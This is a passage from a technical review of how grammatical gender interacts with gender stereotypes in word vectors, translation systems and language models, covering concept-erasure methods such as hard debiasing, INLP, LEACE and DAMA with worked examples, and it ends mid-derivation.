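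Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tested this on Wikipedia text in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They reduced every adjective to its dictionary form, so that only the choice of adjective could differ. Noun gender and adjective choice were indeed related. But a noun's meaning may influence both, so they estimated which adjectives speakers would use if nouns kept their meanings and only the gender changed:

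p(a | do(G = g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) · p(n)

Here *a* is an adjective, *g* a gender and *n* a noun's meaning. The sum assigns every noun the gender *g* and averages over noun meanings, weighted by how often each occurs in the text. With meaning held constant this way, the relationship was close to zero and not significant. The result depends on how well a noun's vector represents its meaning. Still, it suggests that the mixing comes mostly from the agreeing forms, and extends that conclusion to Hebrew.

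### Same gender, closer vectors

Gonen and colleagues measured the effect on 529 pairs of inanimate nouns from SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. They compared the average cosine similarity of pairs that share a gender in Italian with the average for pairs that don't. They then made the same comparison with the English translations to see how much of the difference comes from meaning, and repeated the process for German.

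| Vectors | Pairs that share a gender | Pairs that don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English translations of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

They then tried the standard English debiasing method, which finds a direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and deletes it from words that should be neutral. Every inanimate noun then scored zero on that direction, but the Italian gap only fell from 0.057 to 0.049. The amount by which it exceeded the English gap fell by 17%. The vectors evidently carried grammatical gender along other directions too.

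Deleting the line between "he" and "she" left most of the grouping by grammatical gender in place, which helps anyone who wants to keep agreement intact. But stereotypes may survive in the same way. Zhou and colleagues cite work on English in which words with a gender bias still clustered together after debiasing. They add that the clustering test doesn't transfer directly to Spanish, where masculine and feminine words also cluster for grammatical reasons.

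Changing the text before training did work. Gonen and colleagues used a version of word2vec, a program for learning word vectors, that can alter a word's neighbours without altering the word itself. In Italian they changed all the neighbours to their feminine forms, and in German they replaced them with dictionary forms. The Italian gap fell to 0.013, a 92% reduction, and the German gap fell to the English level. The new vectors also matched human similarity ratings slightly better.

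These results took a lot of manual correction, since a first attempt reduced the gap by only 35% in Italian and 12% in German. One problem was that the Italian article *delle* has two masculine counterparts, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. If a program always changed *delle* to *degli*, then *degli* would appear unusually often around feminine nouns, and the vectors would pick up gender from that frequency alone. Even a faint trace of agreement in the text is therefore enough for word vectors to encode a noun's gender.

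The grammatical signal can also be stronger than the stereotype. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained vectors on film and television subtitles in German, Spanish, Dutch and English. They used the Word Embedding Association Test. It scores a word by its average cosine with words for men minus its average cosine with words for women, then compares two groups of words:

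effect size = (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) / standard deviation of all scores

The effect size can be at most 2 when the two groups are the same size. Comparing masculine with feminine nouns for objects gave 1.9 in both German and Spanish. Comparing career words with family words, the usual test of stereotype, gave 1.6 in English but only 0.85 in German, and neither the German nor the Spanish result was significant. A value near 2 means that the groups hardly overlap and doesn't show how far apart they are, but the unstandardised differences were also larger for grammar.

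German and Spanish text does not necessarily contain less stereotyping, because grammatical gender may hide it. A feminine noun for something in the office is associated with women whatever people think about careers. Replacing all words with their dictionary forms greatly reduced the grammatical effect, but it also reduced the career stereotype in English and German, so it did not affect grammatical gender alone. In English, it turned "she" into "he", which removes a cue to the person's gender.

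### What overlap costs

Zhou and colleagues estimated separate semantic and grammatical gender directions in Spanish and French. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they partly overlap. The grammatical direction identified the gender of nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

Let the stereotype direction be s = (1, 0) and the grammatical direction g = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Suppose *mesa*, "table", lies exactly at g, so its reading along g is 1. Its reading along s is 0.6, even though the word carries no gender stereotype, because the two directions overlap. Ablating s sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 0.8). The new reading along g is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the edit has removed 36% of the grammatical signal.

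If the cosine is *c*, ablating s leaves 1 − c² of the signal. With a cosine of 0, *mesa* is at (0, 1) and loses nothing. With a cosine of 0.9, it moves from about (0.9, 0.44) to (0, 0.44), and 0.19 of the signal remains. The loss grows slowly at first and then steeply as the cosine increases.

These figures assume that a later part of the model still reads gender along the old g. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors could do better, because the point (0, 0.8) is still 0.8 from zero along the second axis. A researcher who tests an edit by training a new classifier may therefore find more grammatical gender than the model can use.

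Zhou and colleagues protect the grammar by subtracting the shared part from the semantic direction before they edit:

d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g

Here d_PCA is the direction found from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre*, and d_g is the grammatical direction. In the example, this turns s into (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to g. Ablating the new direction does not move *mesa*, but it leaves some of the stereotype in stereotyped words. A word at (1, 0), with a stereotype reading of 1 and no other content, moves to (0.36, 0.48) and keeps a stereotype reading of 0.36.

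| Cosine between the directions | Grammar left after ablating s | Stereotype left after ablating s | Grammar left with the protected edit | Stereotype left with the protected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.389 (measured) | 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

The plain edit removes the part that grammar and stereotype share, which damages grammar, while the protected edit keeps that part and so leaves some stereotype behind. At the measured overlap, either problem is modest, but at an overlap of 0.9 neither edit would be much use. However, the measurement used the direction between men and women, which carries factual gender as well as stereotype. The overlap between grammar and stereotype alone could be higher or lower.

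Zhou and colleagues' direction carries factual gender, so they removed it from inanimate nouns but not from pairs such as *enfermero* and *enfermera*. They shifted each pair along the direction until both words were equally far from zero. If *enfermera* were at 0.5 and *enfermero* at −0.3, moving both by −0.1 would put them at 0.4 and −0.4. This removes the imbalance while keeping the two words as far apart as before.

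In the original Spanish vectors, the feminine forms of occupations lay further out than the masculine ones and further from the English word. For example, "lawyer" was closer to *abogado* than to *abogada*. The edit reduced a score for this imbalance from 3.69 to 0.31 on 58 Spanish occupations and from 2.34 to 0.24 on 23 French ones. A large drop was expected, because the score is close to the quantity that the edit sets to zero. Agreement with human similarity ratings hardly changed (in Spanish, it went from 0.739 to 0.736). Debiasing the English vectors first and then aligning the Spanish ones with them lowered the Spanish score only to 3.57.

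This study comes closest of the early ones to the edit in question because it targets bias while deliberately preserving grammar. But fixed vectors don't generate sentences, so the results can't show whether a model with these vectors would still write *la enfermera cansada*.

### Taking the grammar out

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) tried to remove grammatical gender from word vectors so that they could measure social bias without it. They used existing fastText vectors, which also reflect the letters inside words, for French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. For each language, they trained a linear classifier to separate masculine from feminine inanimate nouns and deleted the direction it used, then repeated both steps on the edited vectors. The concept erasure method INLP uses the same repetition, while the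 later method LEACE erases a concept in one step.

Accuracy started above 96% and averaged about 75% after one deletion. It took around 15 rounds of deletion to fall to 50%, the level of guessing. This is further evidence that grammatical gender is spread over several directions, which limits how well the two-dimensional example represents a real model. A single cosine describes only one pair of directions, and an edit may overlap with directions that nobody has measured.

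The next test was whether masculine nouns were still closer to words such as "father", and feminine nouns to words such as "mother", after the edit. The nouns came in pairs with similar meanings but opposite grammatical genders, such as the Italian words for "molecule" and "atom", to keep stereotypes out of the comparison. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which the edit reduced the gap that Gonen and colleagues measured.

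| Language | Effect size before | Effect size after | Drop | Gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs closed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 | 0.40 | 1.42 | 53% |
| German | 1.55 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Italian | 1.79 | 0.58 | 1.21 | 61% |
| Polish | 1.85 | 1.34 | 0.51 | 36% |
| Spanish | 1.83 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 40% |

The drop averaged 1.3 in French, German and Italian, and 0.56 in Polish and Spanish. In Polish and Spanish, a large and statistically significant association remained even though the classifiers could no longer distinguish the genders. The edit was also less effective in these two languages when Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan repeated it on word2vec vectors. They suggest that Polish may be harder to edit because it has more than two gender classes. That doesn't explain Spanish, which has two, or German, which has three and had one of the largest drops.

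The choice of measure may partly explain these results. German did well on effect size but worst on the gap between pairs, so the languages' order of difficulty depends on the measure. Effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the scores, so it can stay high even when an edit removes most of the difference, if the edit also shrinks the spread within each group.

After grammatical gender was removed from the word vectors, the measured stereotype rose by an average of 0.24 across ten tests, two in each of five languages. The association of men with careers and women with family rose in all five languages, from 1.31 to 1.52 in Spanish for example, and was significant in each. The Italian association of men with science and women with the humanities rose from −0.01 to 0.35, though the new value wasn't significant. The science tests had odd starting values partly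 because the lists of humanities words contained more masculine nouns than the lists of science words, which pulled the humanities towards men.

Factual gender seems to have survived as well. The edited vectors solved analogies such as "man is to woman as nephew is to niece" about as accurately as before, although the published scores combine these with analogies about capital cities. At least by these measures, removing grammatical gender fairly thoroughly left both kinds of social information in place. If social gender lay entirely at right angles to the deleted directions, a researcher could also delete it without affecting grammatical gender. Effect sizes can't show whether it does, because they stay the same if all the scores shrink by the same factor.

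### Vectors that depend on the sentence

These vectors all give a word one fixed position. In a modern language model, the vector for *mesa* changes with the sentence around it. Xiao and Li carried out a similar removal on these context-dependent vectors in four models: BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both. They used 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French inanimate nouns, and tested on 100 pairs of occupation words in each language.

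Each noun appeared in ten short template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia. Xiao and Li took the noun's vector from the model's final layer and estimated the grammatical direction in three ways. The centroid method subtracts the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine ones. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and a support vector machine (SVM) find the direction that best separates the two groups. They then deleted the direction and scored how much gender the nouns had lost and how much the occupations had kept, with 1 as the ideal for both.

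| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

This edit is the reverse of debiasing, and a Spanish model that wrote with such vectors might well have trouble choosing between *la mesa* and *el mesa*. An edit also scores higher on occupation preservation for keeping any difference between forms such as *actor* and *actriz*, including any stereotype it contains.

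The formulas for the two scores have a more basic problem. Xiao and Li delete the direction d from a vector e and then measure the cosine between the result and the same d:

e' = e − (e · d)d, so e' · d = e · d − (e · d)(d · d) = 0

The result is zero for every word because d has length 1. Noun reduction would therefore always be 1 and occupation preservation always 0, whatever the model or method. Testing on held-out nouns doesn't change this, because they lose the same direction. The published scores must come from a different measurement. A later passage refers to a gap along the "raw semantic gender direction". Measuring that gap would make sense, and it may be what the program computed.

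If so, the two-dimensional picture gives a rough idea of the overlap. Deleting g from a word that lies along s leaves 1 − c² of its reading along s, or less if the word also has a grammatical component on the same side, as *actriz* does. Keeping 0.821 of the reading would then imply a cosine of at most about 0.42, not far from the 0.389 that Zhou and colleagues measured in fixed vectors. This is only a consistency check, because 0.821 is an average over models and languages and the axis is uncertain.

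The comparison also favored the centroid method. Deleting the difference between two group averages makes the averages equal in every direction. If the score compares group averages, as it appears to, the centroid method must do almost perfectly on the nouns used to estimate it and nearly as well on similar ones. Its win is therefore weak evidence that grammatical gender is a shift between two averages rather than a boundary between two groups. LDA may have preserved occupations better only because it removed less.

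Xiao and Li also conclude that template sentences give a purer grammatical direction than natural text. But in their results without weighting, templates had the better harmonic mean in three of the six combinations of language and model, and Wikipedia sentences did in the other three. The templates contain articles that agree with the noun, such as *la* or *el*, so the direction may partly reflect the article's gender. None of the tests has a model produce a word that must agree with a noun.

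### From vectors to pictures

Image generators turn a prompt into vectors that guide the picture they produce, so they can show whether grammatical gender affects a model's output. Saeed and colleagues used DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro in the study of nouns such as *une sentinelle* described earlier. Masculine nouns produced significantly more men than their English equivalents in all 15 combinations of language and generator, by 51 percentage points on average.

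The effect of feminine nouns was much weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The English figure of 28% women given earlier comes from the paper's summary, but the detailed results give about 35%, which leaves a difference of only 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in 7 of the 15 combinations, and in some of those feminine nouns lowered the share of women. With DALL-E 3, feminine nouns reduced the share from 53% to 25% in German and from 50% to 26% in Russian. Compared with Chinese prompts, feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 points. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have already corrected the English results for stereotypes, which would raise the English baseline, but they can't confirm this from their data.

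The noun's gender may not be the only cause of these shifts. Besides the agreeing words mentioned earlier, one German prompt changes *seine Aufgabe* to *ihre Aufgabe*, which a reader could take as "his task" and "her task". Some nouns also have the wrong article. For example, the French list treats the feminine noun *sage-femme* ("midwife") as masculine, giving *un sage-femme*.

Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that the generic masculine helps explain the difference between masculine and feminine nouns. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) found that the same prompt produced a different balance of men and women in different languages, which they attribute to the generic masculine in German, Italian, French and Spanish. The convention doesn't apply directly to Saeed and colleagues' nouns, which have no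 counterpart of the other gender, but a generator could have learned from other nouns that a masculine form usually goes with a picture of a man. Friedrich and colleagues also tried the German gender star, a neutral spelling that combines *Jurist* and *Juristin* ("lawyer") as *Jurist\*in*. It could change the person in the picture from a man to a woman, but not from a woman to a man. They think this is probably because of how generators split words into pieces, and the neutral spelling does end in *-in*, the feminine ending.

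## What happens to inflection when gender is erased inside a translation system?

A translation system writes whole sentences, so it can show what an edit does to inflection, which fixed word vectors can't. An English sentence may show a mechanic's gender only in a later pronoun, or not at all, while Hebrew, Russian and Spanish normally need a gendered noun and matching words around it. An edit that weakens a stereotype leads the system to translate more female mechanics as *mecánicas*, and any damage to the grammar appears as endings that no longer match.

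### Hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE

Researchers have tried three erasure methods on translation systems. All three learn a transformation of a trained model's vectors, so the model needs no retraining.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced hard debiasing for English word vectors. They found the main direction of difference within ten pairs such as "she" and "he", removed it from every word that should be neutral, and scaled each result back to length 1. This step skips words with factual gender, such as "queen". Finally, equalising moves the members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both.

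*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP repeats the cycle that Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used on nouns, training a linear classifier and deleting its direction, until no linear classifier does better than guessing. On English word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender from the edited vectors 85.0% of the time. INLP therefore hides gender only from linear classifiers, and most layers of a translation model are not linear. The classifiers' gender labels came from each word's position between "he" and "she", so they mixed factual gender with stereotype.

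LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. An equivalent condition is that the vectors have zero covariance with the labels, meaning that no coordinate tends to rise or fall with gender. LEACE makes the smallest change that meets this condition:

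minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

Here *X* is a vector with its average already subtracted, *Z* is the gender label and *P* is the matrix that carries out the edit. The solution, for a vector *x* with average E[X], is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X])

The matrix *W* "whitens" the data by removing correlations between coordinates and making the data vary equally in all directions. The projection Π then picks out the part that covaries with gender, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

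An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, g + u and u, where g is 1 for words associated with women and −1 for words associated with men, and u measures something unrelated to gender, such as how medical the word is. "Nurse", with g = 1 and u = 2, is at (3, 2).

| Method | What it deletes | "Nurse" after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing (before rescaling) | the whole first number | (0, 2) |
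| INLP | the difference between the numbers, then their sum | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | *g* only | (2, 2) |

Pairs such as "woman" and "man" differ only in the first number, so hard debiasing deletes that number and the medical information in it. INLP's first classifier uses the difference between the two numbers, which equals *g*. Deleting that direction moves "nurse" to (2.5, 2.5), where *g* still adds 0.5 to each number. A second classifier can use this remainder, and deleting its direction leaves nothing. LEACE subtracts *g* from the first number and keeps *u* in both.

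The difference is also large in real models. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an English language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

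### Erasing gender in OPUS-MT

In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) applied all three methods to OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, translating from English into Hebrew, Russian and German. An encoder processes the English sentence, and a decoder writes the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Iluz and colleagues edited the embedding tables, which hold one vector for each token. The encoder input table supplies vectors for the English sentence, and the decoder input table supplies them for the translation written so far. The model chooses the next token by comparing its current state with the vectors in the decoder output table.

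The experiments also varied which tokens were edited: every token, all tokens in a profession's name, or only profession names that are a single token. Native speakers translated the ten gender pairs and the list of professions into each target language. The test measured accuracy on the 1,584 WinoMT sentences in which a person's gender contradicts the stereotype, such as one that refers to a lawyer as "she".

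Editing every token garbled the translations so badly that Iluz and colleagues left those results out. Restricting the edit to professions avoided this.

| Tokens edited | Hebrew | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 41.0 | 57.7 |
| All professions | 48.3 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Single-token professions | 48.4 | 41.2 | 61.9 |

The gains are modest, at about 44 sentences in Hebrew, 67 in German and 3 in Russian. Each figure for an edited model is also the highest from six combinations of table and method (hard debiasing or INLP). Choosing the best of six could easily produce the Russian gain even if the edits did nothing useful.

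The location of the edit mattered more. Averaged over the three languages, accuracy was 48.1% before any edit.

| Table edited | Hard debiasing | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

LEACE improved accuracy by 5.7 points at the decoder and lowered it by 4.7 at the encoder input. Iluz and colleagues suggest that INLP and LEACE work best after all the nonlinear layers because they are linear methods, while hard debiasing has a nonlinear step. But LEACE did just as well at the decoder input, which comes before all of the decoder's layers, and hard debiasing also deletes a direction linearly, with only a rescaling afterwards. The difference might come from the language, because the encoder edit changes English profession words, while the decoder edits change words that have masculine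 and feminine forms.

INLP's gains came with lower BLEU scores on ordinary text, while hard debiasing and LEACE hardly changed those scores. This fits the invented example, in which INLP deletes much more than gender.

Iluz and colleagues also applied hard debiasing at the encoder input and checked some of the Hebrew translations by hand. The edit changed 184 of the 1,584 translations. It corrected the profession's gender in 32% of those (about 59) and made it wrong in 3% (about 6). In the other 65%, it did not affect the gender of the profession under test, though it sometimes changed the other person's. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the auditor changed from masculine to feminine. Both forms are acceptable, since the English doesn't specify the auditor's gender.

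### Why would erasing gender improve it?

A translation system with less information about gender gets gender right more often. A likely reason is that the profession and the pronoun favor different genders, and the edit weakens only the profession's influence. Suppose "mechanic" contributes −2 to the score for a feminine form and "she" contributes +1.5. The total is −0.5, so the system writes the masculine. If an edit halves the profession's contribution to −1, the total becomes +0.5 and the system writes the feminine. This works only if the edit doesn't change the contribution of "she", which is one reason to restrict it to professions.

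That account fits the encoder better than the decoder. The vectors for the masculine and feminine forms of "mechanic" in the decoder output table help determine which form the system writes. Erasing gender from them should weaken both the pronoun's influence and the stereotype's, yet LEACE did best there. Iluz and colleagues did not measure the two influences separately.

The accuracy scores could also have risen without the systems using pronouns any better. If half the people in the test are women, a system that chose gender at random would score about 50%, more than the unedited Hebrew and Russian systems. Every person in these sentences contradicts the stereotype, so any move away from it counts as a correction. The hand check has the same limitation. A fair test also needs sentences about female nurses and male mechanics, to see whether the edit makes those translations worse.

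Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested both sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. They applied the same hard debiasing of single-token professions to OPUS-MT's encoder for Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points in Spanish, 0.5 in French and 0.8 in Ukrainian, and fell by 0.2 in Russian. General translation quality, measured by COMET, hardly changed. Gains on sentences that contradict the stereotype may therefore be partly offset by losses on sentences that fit it, though the comparison is loose because only Russian appears in both studies.

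They also drew 128 translations of each sentence from the system to measure how often it produces each form. In one sentence, a mechanic called to say that "she" had completed the repair. After the edit, the number of translations with a feminine mechanic rose from 43 to 55 in Spanish and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian. But in Ukrainian, the edit had replaced a masculine default for this word with a feminine one. When the sentence used "they" instead of "she", every Ukrainian translation had a masculine mechanic before the edit and a feminine mechanic after it. The Spanish, French and Russian systems still always used the masculine with "they".

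A system without a stereotype should produce more varied translations when the English leaves gender open than when a pronoun specifies it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured variety with a form of entropy, which is higher when the sampled translations differ more in meaning. Hard debiasing brought the Spanish and French systems slightly closer to this ideal but moved the Russian system away from it. In Russian, entropy was higher with "they" (1.68) than with "he" or "she" (1.56) before debiasing, but lower afterwards (0.97 against 1.05).

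### The difficulty with Russian

Iluz and colleagues attribute the weak Russian result to tokenisation. Russian nouns have many case endings, so fewer whole words are in the model's vocabulary. Only 59% of the Russian professions were single tokens, compared with 65% in Hebrew and 83% in German, so an edit to single-token professions affects fewer professions in Russian. Editing the pieces of words that were split into several tokens didn't help either, perhaps because a piece doesn't carry the gender association of the whole word.

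Tokenisation probably explains only part of the difference. The share of single-token professions was just six percentage points higher in Hebrew than in Russian, but accuracy rose by 2.8 points in Hebrew and 0.2 in Russian. With only three languages, many other differences between them could produce the same ranking.

Another explanation is Russian usage. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that speakers often use the masculine *vrač*, "doctor", for a woman, because the feminine *vračixa* is considered rude. The verb may then be feminine although the noun is masculine. OPUS-MT produced this pattern in *perevozčik poblagodarila*, "the courier thanked", where only the verb shows that the courier is a woman. A program that checks only the noun counts the translation as masculine. An edit could therefore make Russian verbs match a pronoun's gender more often without raising the accuracy score.

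### Agreement went unmeasured

None of these scores measures whether the edited systems still got agreement right. The WinoMT score and the hand check by Iluz and colleagues covered only the gender of professions, and BLEU can't single out agreement errors. Editing every token garbled the output, so erasure can badly damage a translation. BLEU barely changed after LEACE, which makes damage on that scale unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional wrong endings.

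A test of agreement in Russian would also need to score profession nouns and inanimate nouns separately. *Perevozčik poblagodarila* combines a masculine noun with a feminine verb, which is normal usage for some professions when the person is a woman. With an inanimate noun such as *žurnal*, "magazine", a feminine verb would be wrong.

An earlier English-to-Spanish study shows how a translation system can give one noun the correct gender and leave another masculine. In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) trained translation systems that started from debiased word vectors, rather than editing a finished system. Their test sentences followed the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a refrigeration mechanic", and they counted how often "friend" became the feminine *amiga*. Several systems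 wrote *mi amiga trabaja como mecánico de refrigeración*, which counted as a success even though "mechanic" is masculine. Only one of the ten systems wrote *mecánica* in this sentence, and it used vectors trained to confine gender to certain dimensions.

The counts varied too much to show that debiasing helped. With "her" in the sentence, the system without pretrained vectors already wrote *amiga* 99.8% of the time. Hard-debiased vectors gave 100% in the encoder but 12% in the decoder. Vectors without debiasing gave 2.6% in the encoder and 100% when used in both. These swings may come more from differences between training runs than from gender in the starting vectors, which training then changed. BLEU stayed between 29.1 and 30.7 for every system, including those that almost never wrote *amiga*.

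### Other languages and newer methods

OPUS-MT is small by current standards, with six encoder and six decoder layers, so these results may not carry over to the large language models now used for translation. In other work on a Semitic language, Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020), in *AraWEAT*, measured gender bias in Arabic word vectors but did not try to remove it. In vectors trained on Arabic news, the bias grew steadily between 2007 and 2017.

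Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried four debiasing methods on language models for Maltese, a Semitic language with strong Romance influences. Further training on text with gendered words swapped worked best. On a test where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, it moved the Maltese-only model from 55.4 to 49.2. But 25.5% of a sample of 200 swapped sentences had grammatical errors, because the words were swapped in the naive way that Zmigrod and colleagues had shown to damage grammar in Spanish. Galea and Borg acknowledge the errors but did not measure how they affected the model's own grammatical agreement.

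Newer erasure methods try to remove information that linear methods leave behind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a nonlinear edit that converts a vector from one gender to the other, and tests it on the language model Llama-2-7B. After the edit, the model favored words of the new gender in 99.2% of cases, and newly trained classifiers recovered the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%. Adding a gender direction instead changed the model's preference in 92.6% of cases but raised recovery of the original gender to 99.3%. The nonlinear edit also removed some information besides gender, lowering accuracy at recovering a person's profession by 6.7 points.

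Another approach is to specify what the edit must preserve. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses, hides one property from linear classifiers, as LEACE does, but also preserves the vectors' covariance with a second property. If the second property were the grammatical gender of nouns, such an edit could avoid the trade-off in the earlier two-dimensional example, where stereotype lay along (1, 0) and grammar along (0.6, 0.8). A slanted projection can send the first direction to zero and leave the second unchanged, but it distorts other words, and the distortion grows as the two directions get closer. A word at (0, 1) would move to (0.75, 1), or to about (2.06, 1) if the cosine between the directions were 0.9 instead of 0.6. 2DAMA, a method for editing language models, applies the idea of a protected property to factual gender.

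## Can an edit erase the stereotype while protecting factual gender?

Iluz and colleagues could leave "queen" unchanged in OPUS-MT because they edited only the embeddings of professions. Deeper in a model, "nurse" and "queen" pass through the same weights, so editing those weights requires another way to distinguish stereotypes from factual gender.

Researchers at Charles University in Prague have worked on this problem since 2022. In *Don’t Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) looked for gender bias and factual gender in English by probing, which means training a simple predictor to read a property from a model's vectors. They define bias as a correlation between a word and a gender, and factual gender as "a grammatical or semantic property". The second definition covers both the gender of "queen" and the gender of Spanish *mesa* ("table"). Combining the two causes no problem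 in English, but the group's later work extends to German and Czech, where the difference matters.

### DAMA

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, went on to edit a model's weights. They call the method DAMA and tested it on the LLaMA family of English-centred models. To measure the two signals, they gave the model prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and recorded the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". Annotators had already scored each word twice, from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for factual gender and once for stereotype. "Lifeguard" scores 0 and 0.6. A linear fit then estimates how much each score affects the model:

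y = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

Here *y* is the difference in probability, *x_s* the stereotype score and *x_f* the factual score. The coefficient *a_s* measures the influence of stereotype, *a_f* the influence of factual gender, and *b* the masculine default. A selective edit would reduce *a_s* to zero and leave *a_f* unchanged.

Limisiewicz and colleagues decided where to edit by adding noise to the profession word and then restoring the original output of one feed-forward layer at a time. (Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately.) Restoring the lower layers at the profession word, or layers 18 to 25 of 32 at the end of the prompt, brought back the most gender signal. They chose to edit layers 18 to 25 because those seemed to carry less factual gender.

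DAMA treats such a layer as a lookup table that takes in a key vector and puts out a value vector. The key is the layer's activation at the last word of a stereotyped prompt. The values are the outputs that would make the model most likely to continue with "he", "she" or "they", which an optimiser finds by trial and adjustment. A statistical method called partial least squares then finds the directions that best connect keys to values, and the edit deletes 256 of them from the layer's output. Since the deletion is a matrix multiplication, it can go straight into the weights:

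W' = (I − P_c) W

*W* is the layer's output matrix, and *P_c* is the projection onto the deleted directions. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

In LLaMA 7B, the edit reduced the stereotype coefficient from 0.235 to −0.005, but it also reduced the factual coefficient from 0.320 to 0.038. Milder edits to larger models cut the stereotype and factual coefficients by 60% and 50% in the 30-billion-parameter model, and by 26% and 21% in the 65-billion-parameter model. The edit was built from stereotyped prompts alone, yet it removed almost as large a share of factual gender as of stereotype, even in layers that Limisiewicz and colleagues had picked for carrying little factual gender. The design makes this likely, because "nurse" and "queen" both lead to the output "she", and the edit weakens routes to that output.

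Fine-tuning was more selective. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced the 7B model's stereotype coefficient by 39% and its factual coefficient by only 18%. But it also nearly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 26.1 to 51.1, while DAMA raised it only to 28.9.

### Adding a signal to protect

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) introduces 2DAMA, a new version of the method that adds a second set of prompts to specify what the edit should keep. The stereotype set puts 219 professions without factual gender into 11 templates, which gives 2,409 prompts. The factual set uses the same templates with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", which gives 286 prompts, although the appendix lists 23 pairs. 2DAMA also replaces partial least squares with LEACE, which removes the need to choose the number of deleted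 directions in advance.

For each edited layer, the method computes how the layer's output *X* covaries with the gendered values from the stereotype prompts, *Z_b*, and with those from the factual prompts, *Z_f*. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the second set would be unnecessary. If they hold, the LEACE edit *P* that removes the stereotype also satisfies

Cov(PX, Z_f) = Cov(X, Z_f)

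and so leaves the link to factual gender exactly as it was. One condition is that *Z_b* and *Z_f* are independent once *X* is known. The other is that *X* covaries with the two signals through orthogonal subspaces, meaning sets of directions at right angles to each other. The idea is simple enough: if the stereotype lies along one axis and factual gender along another, deleting the first axis shouldn't disturb the second.

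The published proof has a gap, though. It treats LEACE's whitening step as if it were a rotation. Whitening also stretches, and stretching can turn a right angle into some other angle. Suppose a layer puts out two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 2 and with a covariance of 1 between them. The stereotype covaries only with x₁, and factual gender only with x₂, so the two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). To remove the stereotype, LEACE replaces x₁ with the best guess of it from x₂:

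(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

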